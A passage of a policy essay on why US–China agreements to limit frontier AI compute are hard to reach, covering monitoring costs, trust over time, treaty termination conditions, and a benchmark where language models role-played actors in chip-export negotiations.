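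American pressure could make this problem worse in AI. The more Beijing believes that Washington wants to hold China back, the more it has to fear from declaring its chips. American developers would similarly worry about inspectors learning their methods. If these risks doubled the effective cost of monitoring in Gan's model, no agreement could start.

AI's civilian uses also make an agreement harder to reach. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that governments want to limit competition over military technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses. In AI, a limit strict enough to reassure a rival could be expensive for the civilian economy.

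### Trusting promises about later years

Even in a fair exchange, each side must trust the other to keep to the deal after receiving its share. Each has reason to want the other to go first, because Washington cannot take back chips that China has installed and China cannot erase what inspectors have learned. They could trade access to chips for inspections in small steps, but each would still worry that the other would stop once it had what it wanted most.

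Both sides may also prefer to wait for better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes the economist Thomas Schelling's trade-off between the shared benefits of a deal and each side's wish for the best deal it can get. An American official who expects the compute gap to widen has reason to delay, and so does a Chinese official who expects domestic chipmakers to narrow it. These expectations can prevent an agreement even though they cannot both be right.

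According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty after leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible. But a new government may drop its predecessor's promises. That risk matters a great deal when one side is supposed to share the benefits of AI years after the other has accepted limits.

### How an agreement would end

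The weaker side will also want to know when the limits will rise. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight existing treaties and frameworks and found that none set specific conditions for ending once its purpose was achieved. Their rules on ending mostly covered expiry and withdrawal. The United States, for example, withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states.

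Finke considers a limit on training compute that would rise as AI became safer. The ideal condition for raising it would measure the real risk, be easy to verify and leave governments some freedom to change course. The candidates all fall short in some respect:

- A fixed date is easy to verify, but it says nothing about safety, and developers can prepare to expand as soon as the limit expires.
- An expert council could judge the risk more accurately, but governments may not accept its judgement.
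- A period without AI accidents is only weak evidence, because the models that caused none would be less capable than the ones the parties wanted to allow. A party that wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident deliberately.

Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could withdraw with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, to give members time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

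A five-year pause would be too long in Gan's baseline case, although Finke's compute limit would allow more progress than a pause. The parties could deal with this by reviewing their monitoring every few months or by limiting new chips. Finke also expects a country with a larger lead to care more about measuring the risk accurately and less about how easily others can verify the result. China might object that such conditions let the United States decide when the limits end. A fixed schedule for raising China's share of the permitted compute would address that objection, but it would give the United States less time to respond to cheating.

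### A simulation with language models

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play 13 actors affected by the American chip controls of October 2022, including the American and Chinese governments, companies from both countries, TSMC, the European Union and India. Each agent received information about its actor's past behaviour and aims, then proposed joint actions to the others over six rounds.

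The agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors. One group planned an Arizona chip factory that would be closed to China, while Chinese actors created a $50 billion chip fund. When the researchers told each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had both American and Chinese members. Their deals included a verified category of weaker chips and an exchange of compute for safety commitments, but none covered the most advanced chips.

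The simulation is very weak evidence about what governments would do, and the agents' deals are at most suggestions for negotiators to examine. Le and colleagues attribute the difference between the two runs to their instruction, and describe the division into blocs as a strong default, not a constraint. The agents' information came from public records, which capture speeches and lobbying better than private negotiations. The models were also trained on text written after 2022, so they may have repeated a split described in that text. The benchmark scores predictions such as whether a law passes and whom it helps or harms, but not whether coalitions like these would form or last.
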